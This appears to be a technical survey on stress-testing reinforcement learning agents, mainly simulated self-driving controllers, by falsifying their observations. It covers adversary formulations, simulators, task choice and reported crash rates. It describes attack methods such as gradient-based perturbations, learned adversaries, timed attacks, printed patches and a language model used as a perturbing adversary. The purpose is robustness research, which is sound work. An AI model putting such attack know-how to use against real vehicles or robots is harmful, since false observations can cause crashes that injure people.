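# Testing reinforcement learning and driving agents when their observations are attacked: scenarios, crash rates and crash severity

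## How a false observation leads to a crash

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Agents trained this way play video games, walk simulated robots and steer simulated cars. They act on observations, which for a car may be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles or a camera image. Observations can be wrong because sensors have errors, or because someone with access to the data could alter it on purpose. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS. The GPS reading places the car slightly to one side of its true position, and a route that would be safe from the false position ends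 at a wall.

To test how an agent handles false observations, an experimenter alters what it observes within a fixed limit, lets it drive, and counts the crashes. The alterations usually come from an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most harmful change the limit allows, because random changes may miss the few that cause crashes.

### An agent at an intersection

Much of this testing uses the unprotected left turn, in which a car, called the ego vehicle, has to turn left across oncoming traffic without the protection of a green arrow. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulates the turn in the traffic simulator SUMO, with a top speed of 15 metres per second and a 0.5 probability that a new vehicle arrives each second. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses the same manoeuvre and simulator.

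Time runs in short steps. At each one the agent receives an observation, its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions) picks an action, and the simulator moves every vehicle forward a little. One run from start to success, failure or time limit is an episode. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set S of states, here the true positions and speeds of all vehicles;
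- a set A of actions, such as accelerating or waiting;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition, perhaps +1 for clearing the intersection and −1 for a collision;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following the policy from that state onward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

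### Adding the adversary

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial Markov decision process adds an adversary that can change what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the adversary picks an observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s), and the agent acts on ŝ. The next state follows from s and the agent's action. In most experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose values each differ from the true ones by at most ε, the perturbation budget.

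Suppose an oncoming car is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 3.0 seconds, and the ego vehicle needs 3.2 seconds to get across. The agent should wait. If the adversary can shift the distance reading to 51 metres, the gap looks like 3.4 seconds and the agent goes, but the car arrives 0.2 seconds before the ego vehicle has finished crossing.

For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies

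$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

In this equation, the bracket contains the reward for one transition plus the discounted value of the next state s′, where the agent is still under attack. The sum over s′ averages this over the possible next states, and the sum over a averages over the agent's possible actions, with π(a | ŝ) the probability that it picks a after observing ŝ. The minimum means that the adversary chooses the ŝ that makes the result lowest. The false observation ŝ appears only in π, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state s.

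On a small problem, a computer can solve this equation by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess, because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With the policy frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the false observations and whose rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. A worst adversary therefore exists, and standard reinforcement learning can search for it. But for a neural network with continuous observations, a tester cannot check all of B(s) at every step. The tester's attack may therefore be weaker than the worst one, so the true worst case could be worse than the measured result.

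False observations can also defeat an agent that doesn't use a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that crosses a small grid with traps, choosing its actions from an exact table. Without interference, it reaches its target. An adversary that can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly drives it into a trap. The agent's policy is optimal when observations are true, and it fails only because the adversary falsifies them.

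### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that needs neither memory nor randomness and does at least as well as any other from every starting state. When an adversary can alter the agent's observations, such a policy may not exist. The 2020 paper shows this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can report any state as any other.

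| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attack (move in 1, stay in 2 and 3), no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin flip, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Always staying earns the best possible score from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must sometimes move when it observes "1". The adversary can then report "1" when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent sometimes moves there too and no longer gets the best score. No stationary policy (one that applies the same rule to the current observation at every step) is therefore best from all three states.

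Memory helps to some extent. In the grid example, a controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the attack, because a run of past observations and actions reveals where the agent must really be. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with unlimited memory, a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. A best policy against the worst adversary does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. In the paper's version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent's value was 0.857 with no adversary, 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both had it. In a smaller game built by hand, memory on both sides lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. Which agent is more robust may depend on where episodes begin, so the distribution of starting states belongs in the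 description of the test.

### Four disturbances that are easy to confuse

"Robust reinforcement learning" covers several different problems. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, fits them into one loop, with separate modules that corrupt the observation, the action before it takes effect, and the environment itself. It counts hostile opponents as part of the environment. For driving, it is useful to make them a separate category, which gives four kinds of disturbance, and the left turn can illustrate all of them.

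Perturbing observations is the case above: the car is 45 metres away and the agent observes 51.

If the car really is 51 metres away and the agent observes this correctly, the agent is right to go. An action perturbation interferes after that decision. The agent orders full acceleration, but the vehicle delivers only half and is still in the oncoming lane when the other car arrives. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two formal versions, one where a bad action replaces the chosen action with a fixed probability and one where the executed action is a blend of the chosen action and a bad one.

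A change in the dynamics alters the effect of a command but leaves the observation and the command intact. On a wet road, for example, the tyres slip, and a crossing that took 3.2 seconds in training takes 4. The robust Markov decision process models this case by considering worst-case transition probabilities, with the agent observing the true state.

In hostile traffic, another driver's actions cause the danger. For example, an oncoming car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second leaves a gap of 4 seconds, but its driver speeds up to 15 metres per second as soon as the ego vehicle commits to the turn. Formally, this is a game between two players who both observe the true state and change it by acting.

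False observations do not change the road or the traffic. If waiting was safe at the start of the episode, it is still safe with the adversary switched on, so the agent could have avoided the crash by acting differently. Other kinds of disturbance can leave the agent with no safe action, and a crash that no driver could have avoided is poor evidence against the agent.

### Why single frames cannot stand in for episodes

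When a false observation leads a policy to choose a wrong action during an episode, that action also changes the next state. An ego vehicle that has crept a metre into the oncoming lane is in a harder situation than one behind the line, and the adversary can perturb its next observation too. Perturbing recorded observations one at a time and counting how often the chosen action changes would take little compute, but it would miss these later effects.

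The clearest theory of such build-up concerns imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. If the policy has a small chance of erring at each step and cannot recover afterwards, the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat this growth without further assumptions. For example, if the chance of error is one in a thousand at each step, a policy that corrects its errors at once averages 0.1 bad steps in a 100-step episode, while one that never recovers averages about five.

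An agent trained by reinforcement learning has practised in states its own actions led to, so it may recover from errors better than one trained by imitation. But an adversary chooses its perturbations to do harm and can keep applying them. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in reward by multiplying the largest change in the policy's action probabilities by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², again roughly the square of a time horizon. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that factor is about 19,800, but the largest possible loss is 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the perturbation shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A large loss isn't necessarily likely, but small changes in single actions don't prove that the agent is safe over an episode.

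*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes that a "snowball effect" occurs even without an adversary, in which deviations too small to matter over four seconds grow into failures on routes that last minutes. If an agent has memory, a false observation may also remain there after the attack stops. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, tests for this by attacking only the first half of an episode and checking whether the agent recovers in the second.

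Testing on single frames can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often object detectors missed them. They then used those rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective pattern succeeded against the detector 71.2% of the time, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign with any pattern at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

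The detectors missed the sign mostly at distances that matter little for braking. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, as they were in the simulation, the chance of five in a row is about eight in a million, so the tracking software never lost the sign. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack to take the whole car into account, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. Of the 63 works examined in *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software and defences against them, 90.5% tested a single component and only 25.4% tested a whole driving system.

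### What the attacker knows, and whether the loop is closed

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and any defences. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and receive outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Most real attackers don't have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it because they want the worst case.

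A black-box attack can still be strong. The learned adversary in the 2021 paper has no access to the policy's internals, yet it did more damage than the earlier attacks in the comparison. To train, it needs the true state at each step, the agent's reward, and a great many runs against the frozen agent. A tester should state that access too, since an attacker at the roadside would not have it.

In an open-loop test, the agent's actions do not change what it observes next. The tester replays a recording and compares the agent's planned path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions take effect, and each new observation comes from the resulting state. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop score describes the policy in situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop score describes it in situations the policy reached itself.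 The two scores can rank the same systems differently. If the tester replays the left turn with the false reading of 51 metres, the agent will order acceleration, but the recorded car will keep waiting at the line and nothing will hit it. Open-loop studies sometimes report a "collision rate", as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, but it refers to planned paths that no vehicle has driven.

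Even when the ego vehicle is tested in a closed loop, the other vehicles may not respond to it. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle receives freshly simulated observations, but all other traffic follows recorded tracks and cannot react. If the ego vehicle turns too early, an oncoming car will not brake, though a human driver probably would, so some of the resulting collisions are artifacts of the replay.

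### What every test must specify

A crash rate under attack means little until four things stand beside it.

- **Task:** the manoeuvre, the simulator, the traffic and how it reacts, the starting states, and the length of an episode.
- **Attacker:** what it knows, what it may practise on, and how it chooses each perturbation.
- **Budget:** which parts of the observation may change, by how much, in what units, and at how many steps.
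- **Outcome measure:** what counts as a failure, over how many episodes, and the same figure for the agent with no attack.

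## Choosing a driving task and a simulator

The driving task determines which mistakes can cause a crash. An agent that misreads a distance by six metres may hit an oncoming car if it is turning left, but will probably hit nothing if it is following an empty lane. Studies in this area repeatedly use six tasks.

| Task | What the agent must judge | When the risk is highest | Typical crash |
|---|---|---|---|
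| Unprotected left turn | Whether it can clear the junction before the next oncoming car arrives | The few seconds of crossing | An oncoming car hits its front or side |
| On-ramp merge | Which gap on the main road to enter, and at what speed | Near the end of the ramp | Sideswipe, or a rear-end collision at main-road speed |
| Lane change | Whether the space beside it is free, and how fast the car behind that space is closing | While it is between two lanes | Sideswipe, or a faster car runs into it from behind |
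| Highway driving | The distance and relative speed of the car ahead | When that car brakes or a neighbour cuts in | Rear-end collision |
| Roundabout | A gap in the circulating traffic, then the moment to leave | Entry and exit | Angled collision, usually at low speed |
| Lane following | Its own position and heading in the lane | Bends, though errors can build up anywhere | Leaving the road or entering the oncoming lane |

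### What the studies found on each task

According to *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), the risk in a left turn comes in the few seconds when the ego vehicle crosses the intersection. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* traces one attacked episode in which the ego vehicle approaches the intersection for about the first 10 of 30 steps, and four of the five agents crash while crossing, around steps 15 to 20.

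The merge adds a deadline, because the ramp ends. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) tests agents on both the merge and the left turn, with the same observations, actions and speed limit. Without an attack, the agents crashed in at most 2% of episodes on either task. Under the same attack, which task was harder depended on the agent. One trained with the standard algorithm PPO crashed more often in the merge (82.5% of episodes, versus 63.7% in the left turn), while one trained with another, TD3, crashed more often in the left turn (80.5%, versus 56.0% in the merge).

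When several agents drive together, a false observation can harm a vehicle that observes everything correctly. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three cooperating vehicles. Vehicle 1 misreads the position of vehicle 2 and slows down to yield. Vehicle 3 has learned to expect vehicle 1 to keep its speed, so its reaction becomes unpredictable. A test with several agents should therefore count every agent's collisions.

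Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, tested three vehicles at a T-junction. When they attacked only the first vehicle, it still reached its goal in 80% of episodes, while the other two reached theirs in 50% and 60%. The manoeuvres may explain part of the gap, since the first vehicle drove straight on and the others turned left.

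In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a highway-driving agent that chooses among five manoeuvres: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every observed value by the same small amount in whichever direction does more harm. Over 100 episodes per condition, the attack raised the collision rate from 3% to 50% on the highway and from 1% to 69% in a merge. They describe the merge as the simpler task, with fewer interactions, so a task that is easy without an attack can still be a severe test.

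Other drivers can also make a highway dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), once the ego vehicle comes within a trigger distance, a car in the next lane forces its way across with a set probability. A tester who combines this hostile traffic with false observations also needs to test each one alone to tell which caused a crash.

The roundabout task often appears with the highway and merge tasks because the highway-env simulator includes all three. *HanoiWorld* (2026), which tests a driving controller on them without an attack, sets the collision penalty at 5 on the highway and 1 on the other two. It rewards well-chosen lane changes on the highway but penalises lane changes in the merge. Average rewards from the three tasks are therefore not comparable.

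Lane following may involve no other vehicles, so testers need to count lane departures or measure the distance from the lane's centre. Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars, describes an experiment by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir in which perturbed camera images led an agent to drive in circles. When they tampered with its reward instead, it drove against the direction of the road. A count of collisions with other vehicles would miss both failures. Both attacks corrupted what the agent learned during training, whereas in most tests the attack comes after training.

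### The left turn in SUMO

*Less is More*, *Sharpening the Spear*, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* are four studies by overlapping teams that use almost the same left-turn task. The specification they share follows.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Observation | 26 numbers: the ego vehicle's speed and heading, plus the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of six neighbours |
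| Neighbours | The nearest vehicle within 200 m in each of six directions: front, rear, front left, rear left, front right, rear right |
| Action | Acceleration only, from −7.6 to 7.6 m/s² |
| Top speed | 15 m/s |
| Episode | At most 30 steps |
| Traffic density | Probability p that a new vehicle arrives in each second, normally 0.5 |
| Reward per step | Speed divided by 15, minus 1 if there is a collision |
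| Success | Reaching the target lane without a collision |

The other vehicles use SUMO's standard lane-changing model, LC2013. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* also names the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

Several details matter to anyone who repeats the test. One is the length of a step. Fan and colleagues update the ego vehicle's speed by

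$$v(t+1)=v(t)+7.6\,a_t\,\Delta t,$$

where the action $a_t$ lies between −1 and 1, but they give no value for the step length Δt. SUMO's default is one second. At that length an episode lasts half a minute, and the car can brake from top speed to a standstill in two steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the whole episode would last three seconds and the same stop would take 20 steps. An attack limited to five steps, as in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, would cover five seconds in one case and half a second in the other.

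The reward also penalises collisions unusually lightly. A collision subtracts 1 point, as much as the agent earns in a single step at top speed. The larger loss comes from ending the episode early. A crash on step 15 forfeits up to 15 further points, but a crash on step 29 forfeits at most 1, so the agent has little reason to avoid a late crash. By comparison, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* subtracts 320 points for a collision, and Wang, Wang and Aouf subtract 100 for hitting a vehicle and award 20 for reaching the goal.

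This reward also favours speed. Fan and colleagues' PPO agent averaged 13.1 m/s without an attack. A car that stood still for five of its 30 steps could average at most 12.5 m/s, so long waits at the line must have been rare. The agent mostly makes the turn by adjusting its speed to pass between other cars, unlike a cautious human driver.

SUMO can also miss crashes because, by default, it does not check for collisions inside junctions, where most crashes in this task should happen. The tester has to switch on `collision.check-junctions` and should confirm that SUMO records a deliberate crash.

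### Traffic density changes the crash rate without an attack

Fan and colleagues measured collision rates at three densities with no perturbation, over 100 episodes each. SAC is a third standard algorithm, and FNI-RL is a method designed for safer driving.

| Agent | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32% | 10% | 6% |
| SAC | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| TD3 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 2% | 0% |

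The PPO agent crashed most often in the sparsest traffic. The fall in its crash rate from 32% to 10% is too large to be due to chance in 100 episodes, while the SAC agent's rise from 0% to 6% is less certain. The average time between arrivals is 1/p seconds, which is 3.3 seconds at the lowest density and 1.4 at the highest. If p describes a single oncoming lane, the chance of no arrivals for three seconds in a row is (1 − p)³, or 34%, 12.5% and 2.7% at the three densities. Sparse traffic offers many more gaps that look usable. An agent trained at p = 0.5 would also have had less experience of such gaps. Fan and colleagues do not test either explanation.

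Traffic density also limits how much harm an attack can do, because a badly timed turn across an empty road causes no crash. In one comparison by Fan and colleagues, the adversary directly sets the agent's acceleration at moments it chooses. Against the PPO agent, this caused a crash in every episode at p = 0.5 but in only 78% of episodes at p = 0.3. Sparse traffic therefore made the adversary look weaker, and it also made this agent look worse without an attack.

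*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* gives its two test densities as 0.03 and 0.07, whereas the related studies use 0.3 and 0.7. At p = 0.03, a vehicle arrives every 33 seconds on average, so many half-minute episodes would contain no new traffic. The smaller numbers may be a misprint, since one agent's success rate under attack fell below 10% at the higher density, which would be surprising on a nearly empty road. If so, a tester who used the printed values would have about a tenth of the intended traffic.

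### Four simulators

SUMO was built to simulate traffic across whole road networks. Highway-env is a small Python package of two-dimensional traffic scenes. MetaDrive is a lightweight three-dimensional simulator that generates road layouts or rebuilds recorded scenes. CARLA renders detailed towns with the Unreal game engine.

| | SUMO | highway-env | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual observation | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Simulated laser distances and route information; camera optional | Camera images, laser scans or both |
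| Vehicle physics | Cars move along lanes; no tyres or steering forces | Simple geometric model of steering | Rigid bodies in a physics engine | Wheels, suspension and tyre friction |
| Other cars | Rule-based drivers that react | Rule-based drivers that react | Rule-based drivers, or recorded tracks | Built-in autopilot that reacts |
| Speed | High | High | High without camera images | Low, because it renders each scene |

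What an attack changes depends on the kind of observation the agent receives. In SUMO and highway-env, the adversary changes a distance or speed directly, as though it had access to the car's processed data. In CARLA, it usually changes pixels. Wang, Wang and Aouf's agents receive a colour image of 160 by 80 pixels, which contains 38,400 values, compared with 26 values in the SUMO left-turn task. These agents also receive five numbers, including speed and distance from the road's centre, which the attack does not change. An agent that still receives some true information may resist an attack better than one whose whole observation can be altered.

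Simulation speed limits how thorough a test can be. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, each trained agent drives 500 test episodes. Wang, Wang and Aouf run CARLA at 10 frames per second on one high-end graphics card and use 50 episodes per condition. Training the adversary takes longer. *Sharpening the Spear* trains each adversary for 512,000 steps, with five random seeds. At 10 steps per second, that would take about 14 hours per adversary and three days for all five.

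The crash count also depends on whether the other cars react, since cars on recorded tracks never brake for the ego vehicle. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in scenes rebuilt from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. A SAC agent collided in 21.2% of the scenes held back for testing, with traffic following its recorded behaviour and no attack on the observations. When an agent crashes this often without an attack, the tester must compare attacked and unattacked runs of the same scenes to find out how many crashes the attack added.

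Results may also change with the simulator's version. Since December 2024, CARLA has had two lines of releases, with the 0.9 versions using Unreal Engine 4 and version 0.10 using Unreal Engine 5. The two engines render the same street differently, which can affect an agent that drives by camera. The benchmarks SafeBench and Bench2Drive both run on CARLA, so their results depend on the release. For any simulator, the version number and the full configuration file belong with the results.

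### What the action space and episode length hide

An agent that controls only its acceleration cannot swerve around an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at 7.6 m/s², the car needs 14.8 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. A car that could steer might miss it. In four of Hu and colleagues' Waymo-based scenes, a separately trained expert policy took over from the agent and avoided a crash by moving sideways, often while braking.

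The restriction also prevents some crashes. In the SUMO left turn, the simulator steers, so no perturbation can make the ego vehicle drift into a parked car or leave the road. A low crash rate there gives no information about how the agent would steer under attack.

With discrete actions, by contrast, a perturbation either changes the chosen manoeuvre or has no effect at that step. In a CARLA task with a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, for example, Hu and colleagues' agent chooses one of nine combinations of braking or accelerating and moving left or right every half second. If a perturbation changes its choice, the agent can't correct the mistake until its next decision, by which time a car at 15 m/s has travelled 7.5 metres.

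Short episodes miss failures that take time to develop. Thirty steps are enough for one left turn, and Fan and colleagues leave longer drives to future work. Hu and colleagues used a long route with intersections, a roundabout, a traffic light and a highway merge. Their agent controls only acceleration and observes 29 numbers, which cover the same kinds of information as in the left turn, plus the distance to the next traffic light, the light's state and the distance to the next route target. After 1,000 training episodes on one route, they moved the agents to another. Without any attack, the standard agent succeeded less often and had more collisions on the new route. It also ran more red lights, a failure that a test of single left turns could not have revealed.

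Longer episodes also contain more chances to crash. If an agent has a 2% chance of crashing in each manoeuvre, independently of the others, it will crash on 33% of routes with 20 manoeuvres. Comparing collision rates from short and long episodes therefore requires a common unit, such as crashes per manoeuvre or per kilometre.

### Choosing a set of tasks

The set of tasks should begin with the manoeuvres the agent will perform in use, and include at least two that require different judgements. A left turn and a merge both test whether the agent can find a gap in traffic, so adding a highway task in which the car ahead brakes is more useful than adding a second kind of junction. If the real vehicle steers, at least one task must let the agent steer. One longer route can then show whether errors build up from one manoeuvre to the next.

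For an attack's effect to be visible, the agent should rarely crash without perturbations, but crashes must be possible. A simple check is to let an adversary control the agent's actions directly, as Fan and colleagues did. If even that causes few crashes, the traffic is too sparse or otherwise too easy, and a low collision rate under false observations will be weak evidence of robustness. Running every task at several traffic densities, including one the agent did not train on, helps reveal this problem.

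When computing time is limited, researchers can train adversaries and run large numbers of episodes in a fast simulator, then use a smaller set of tests in CARLA to check whether the findings hold with more detailed vehicle physics. For an agent that drives by camera, the main test has to use images from the start, because an attack on a list of distances bypasses the part of the system that interprets images.

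## Tasks outside driving and general robustness benchmarks

A collision between two cars is easy to recognise. In other tasks, an agent can perform badly in many ways without causing harm, so the tester has to define failure before the first episode.

| Task | What counts as a failure | What a false observation might change |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | It falls, or its body hits something | Its estimate of its own tilt |
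| Lunar lander | The body touches the ground, or the craft leaves the area | Height, speed or angle |
| Aircraft | Another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Positions and speeds of nearby aircraft |
| Power grid | Customers lose their supply | Readings of demand and line current |
| Insulin dosing | Blood glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL | The glucose sensor's reading |

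A fall usually ends a robot's episode, but a patient's glucose can leave the target range and return several times a day. For insulin dosing, the share of time glucose spends outside the range is therefore more informative than the share of episodes in which it ever leaves the range. Low readings should be counted separately because low glucose is more immediately dangerous than high glucose.

For aircraft, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses the definition of a near mid-air collision, which does not require the aircraft to touch. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) names the probability of a near mid-air collision as the main safety measure for the collision avoidance systems on large aircraft.

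### Aircraft that come too close

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, trained agents to fly one aircraft to a target while others crossed the same airspace on fixed routes. At each step, the agent chooses one of nine combinations of speed and heading changes. An episode ends when the aircraft reaches the target or has a near mid-air collision, or after 1,000 steps. The simulated airspace is flat, so only horizontal distance matters.

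The four agents use DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. Two of them are "safety-aware". These use one network to estimate the future reward from reaching the target and a second to estimate the future penalties for coming too close to other aircraft, and they reject actions that the second network rates as unsafe. Each agent flew 500 episodes with ten other aircraft and no attack.

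| Agent | Collision rate | Ran out of time | Average steps to target | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, observes all aircraft | 15.0% | 0.0% | 203 | −0.63 |
| Standard, observes the nearest three | 11.8% | 0.0% | 217 | −0.23 |
| Safety-aware, observes all aircraft | 11.8% | 3.8% | 325 | −0.02 |
| Safety-aware, observes the nearest three | 2.0% | 1.8% | 316 | 0.50 |

The safety-aware agents had two networks, so they could be attacked in two ways, both with the fast gradient sign method. One attack chose perturbations to disrupt the safety network, and the other chose them to disrupt the target network. Wang and colleagues give the rates under attack only as curves. The safety attack raised the collision rate and hardly changed the length of the flights. The target attack made flights longer and also raised the collision rate, which they attribute to the extra time in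 the air.

When the attacker perturbed only the 25% of steps at which the safety network most strongly preferred one action, collisions rose as much as when it perturbed every step. These timed attacks had a marked effect only on the agent in the last row, which was the safest without an attack. The other three agents are not necessarily more robust, because the attacker used each agent's own value estimates to decide when to act, and it times its attacks badly when those estimates are poor.

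The study also shows why a rate needs a stated denominator. The third agent in the table has a collision rate of 11.8% but a "conflict rate" of only 1.71%. A conflict means that two aircraft have lost their required separation, which must happen before they can collide, so the two rates cannot both be shares of episodes. The conflict rate is probably a share of time steps.

### Robots that fall or take a wrong turn

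Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They counted it as a failure when the robot fell over or when its base, which carries most of the weight and the sensors, hit something. The only part of the observation their adversary could alter was the robot's estimate of its own orientation. The researchers did not alter the joint sensor readings because those have negligible errors in practice, whereas orientation estimates can be quite inaccurate.

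The adversary could also issue misleading speed commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction and, in simulation, push the robot. Small disturbances together destabilised a controller on flat ground, even though a team had used the same controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition on difficult underground terrain. Because the adversary could combine several kinds of disturbance, the result does not show how often false orientation alone would cause a fall.

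The clearest failure rates from this work are for pushes. Four standard push tests produced no failure in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The adversary could push with at most 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. One of the standard tests used maximum-strength pushes in random directions, so the adversary's advantage came from timing and direction. The 100% failure rate comes from pushes rather than false observations, but it shows that random testing can miss a weakness entirely.

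Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push either way also made the improved controller fall, mostly by pushing from the other side. Testing a defended agent therefore requires a new adversary, because the old one tests only the weakness that training has already addressed.

Physical tests of false observations are rarer. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot to drive around an enclosure by camera, with a reward of 3 for moving forward and −10 for hitting anything. They printed a patch designed to make the robot choose the action it normally rates worst, placed the patch in five positions and turned the robot to 50 viewing angles. An attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded 55% of the time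 when the patch was straight ahead and 33% to 48% of the time when it was elsewhere. An attacker who could only query the network succeeded 50% of the time with the patch straight ahead and 29% to 38% of the time elsewhere.

An attack in this experiment counts as a success if the robot chooses the targeted action, whether or not it crashes. A wrong turn may lead to a wall or into open space, and the robot may correct itself at the next step. The experiment shows that a printed pattern can change a real robot's decision despite imperfect printing and placement, but it gives no collision rate.

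### Robust-Gymnasium

General benchmarks apply the same attacks to many tasks. *Robust Gymnasium*, by Gu and colleagues, has more than sixty tasks from eleven existing collections, including tasks for walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of agents. The user picks a task, one or more "disruptors" and a schedule.

| Disruptor | What it changes | Available modes |
|---|---|---|
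| Observation | The state or the reward that the agent observes | Random, adversarial |
| Action | The action before it takes effect | Random, adversarial |
| Environment | The robot's body, gravity, wind or objects in the workspace | Random, adversarial, internal change, external disturbance |

Some tasks do not support every disruptor. A false reward affects an agent only while it is learning, because a trained policy does not use the reward to choose its actions. The relevant setting for testing a trained agent is a false state.

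A disruptor can act at every step, at intervals or in selected episodes, either during both training and testing or during testing alone. Testing alone is the right setting for an attack that the agent's designers did not anticipate. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state. A PPO agent's reward fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster when the agent had not trained with noise.

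Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the adversary against a PPO agent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. At each attacked step, the model received the state and the latest rewards and returned a slightly altered state. This reduced the reward more than uniform random noise in the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. In their example code, however, the range appears only in the instructions to the language model, and the program passes the altered state to the agent without checking it. Anyone who uses this adversary should clip its output to enforce the perturbation budget.

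These findings describe lost reward, so using one of these tasks as a failure test requires recording falls or other failures separately. The nine tasks in the benchmark's safety collection are a good place to start because they already include constraints such as speed limits and not falling.

### RoAd-RL and the area under the curve

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library that combines agents, attacks and defences, and a benchmark that runs them in every combination. DQN, PPO and SAC agents were each trained on two tasks: landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and driving in highway-env. The resulting six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence) give 192 configurations. The published results show only seven defence settings. The missing one is probably clipping observations to a fixed range, a defence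 the library also includes.

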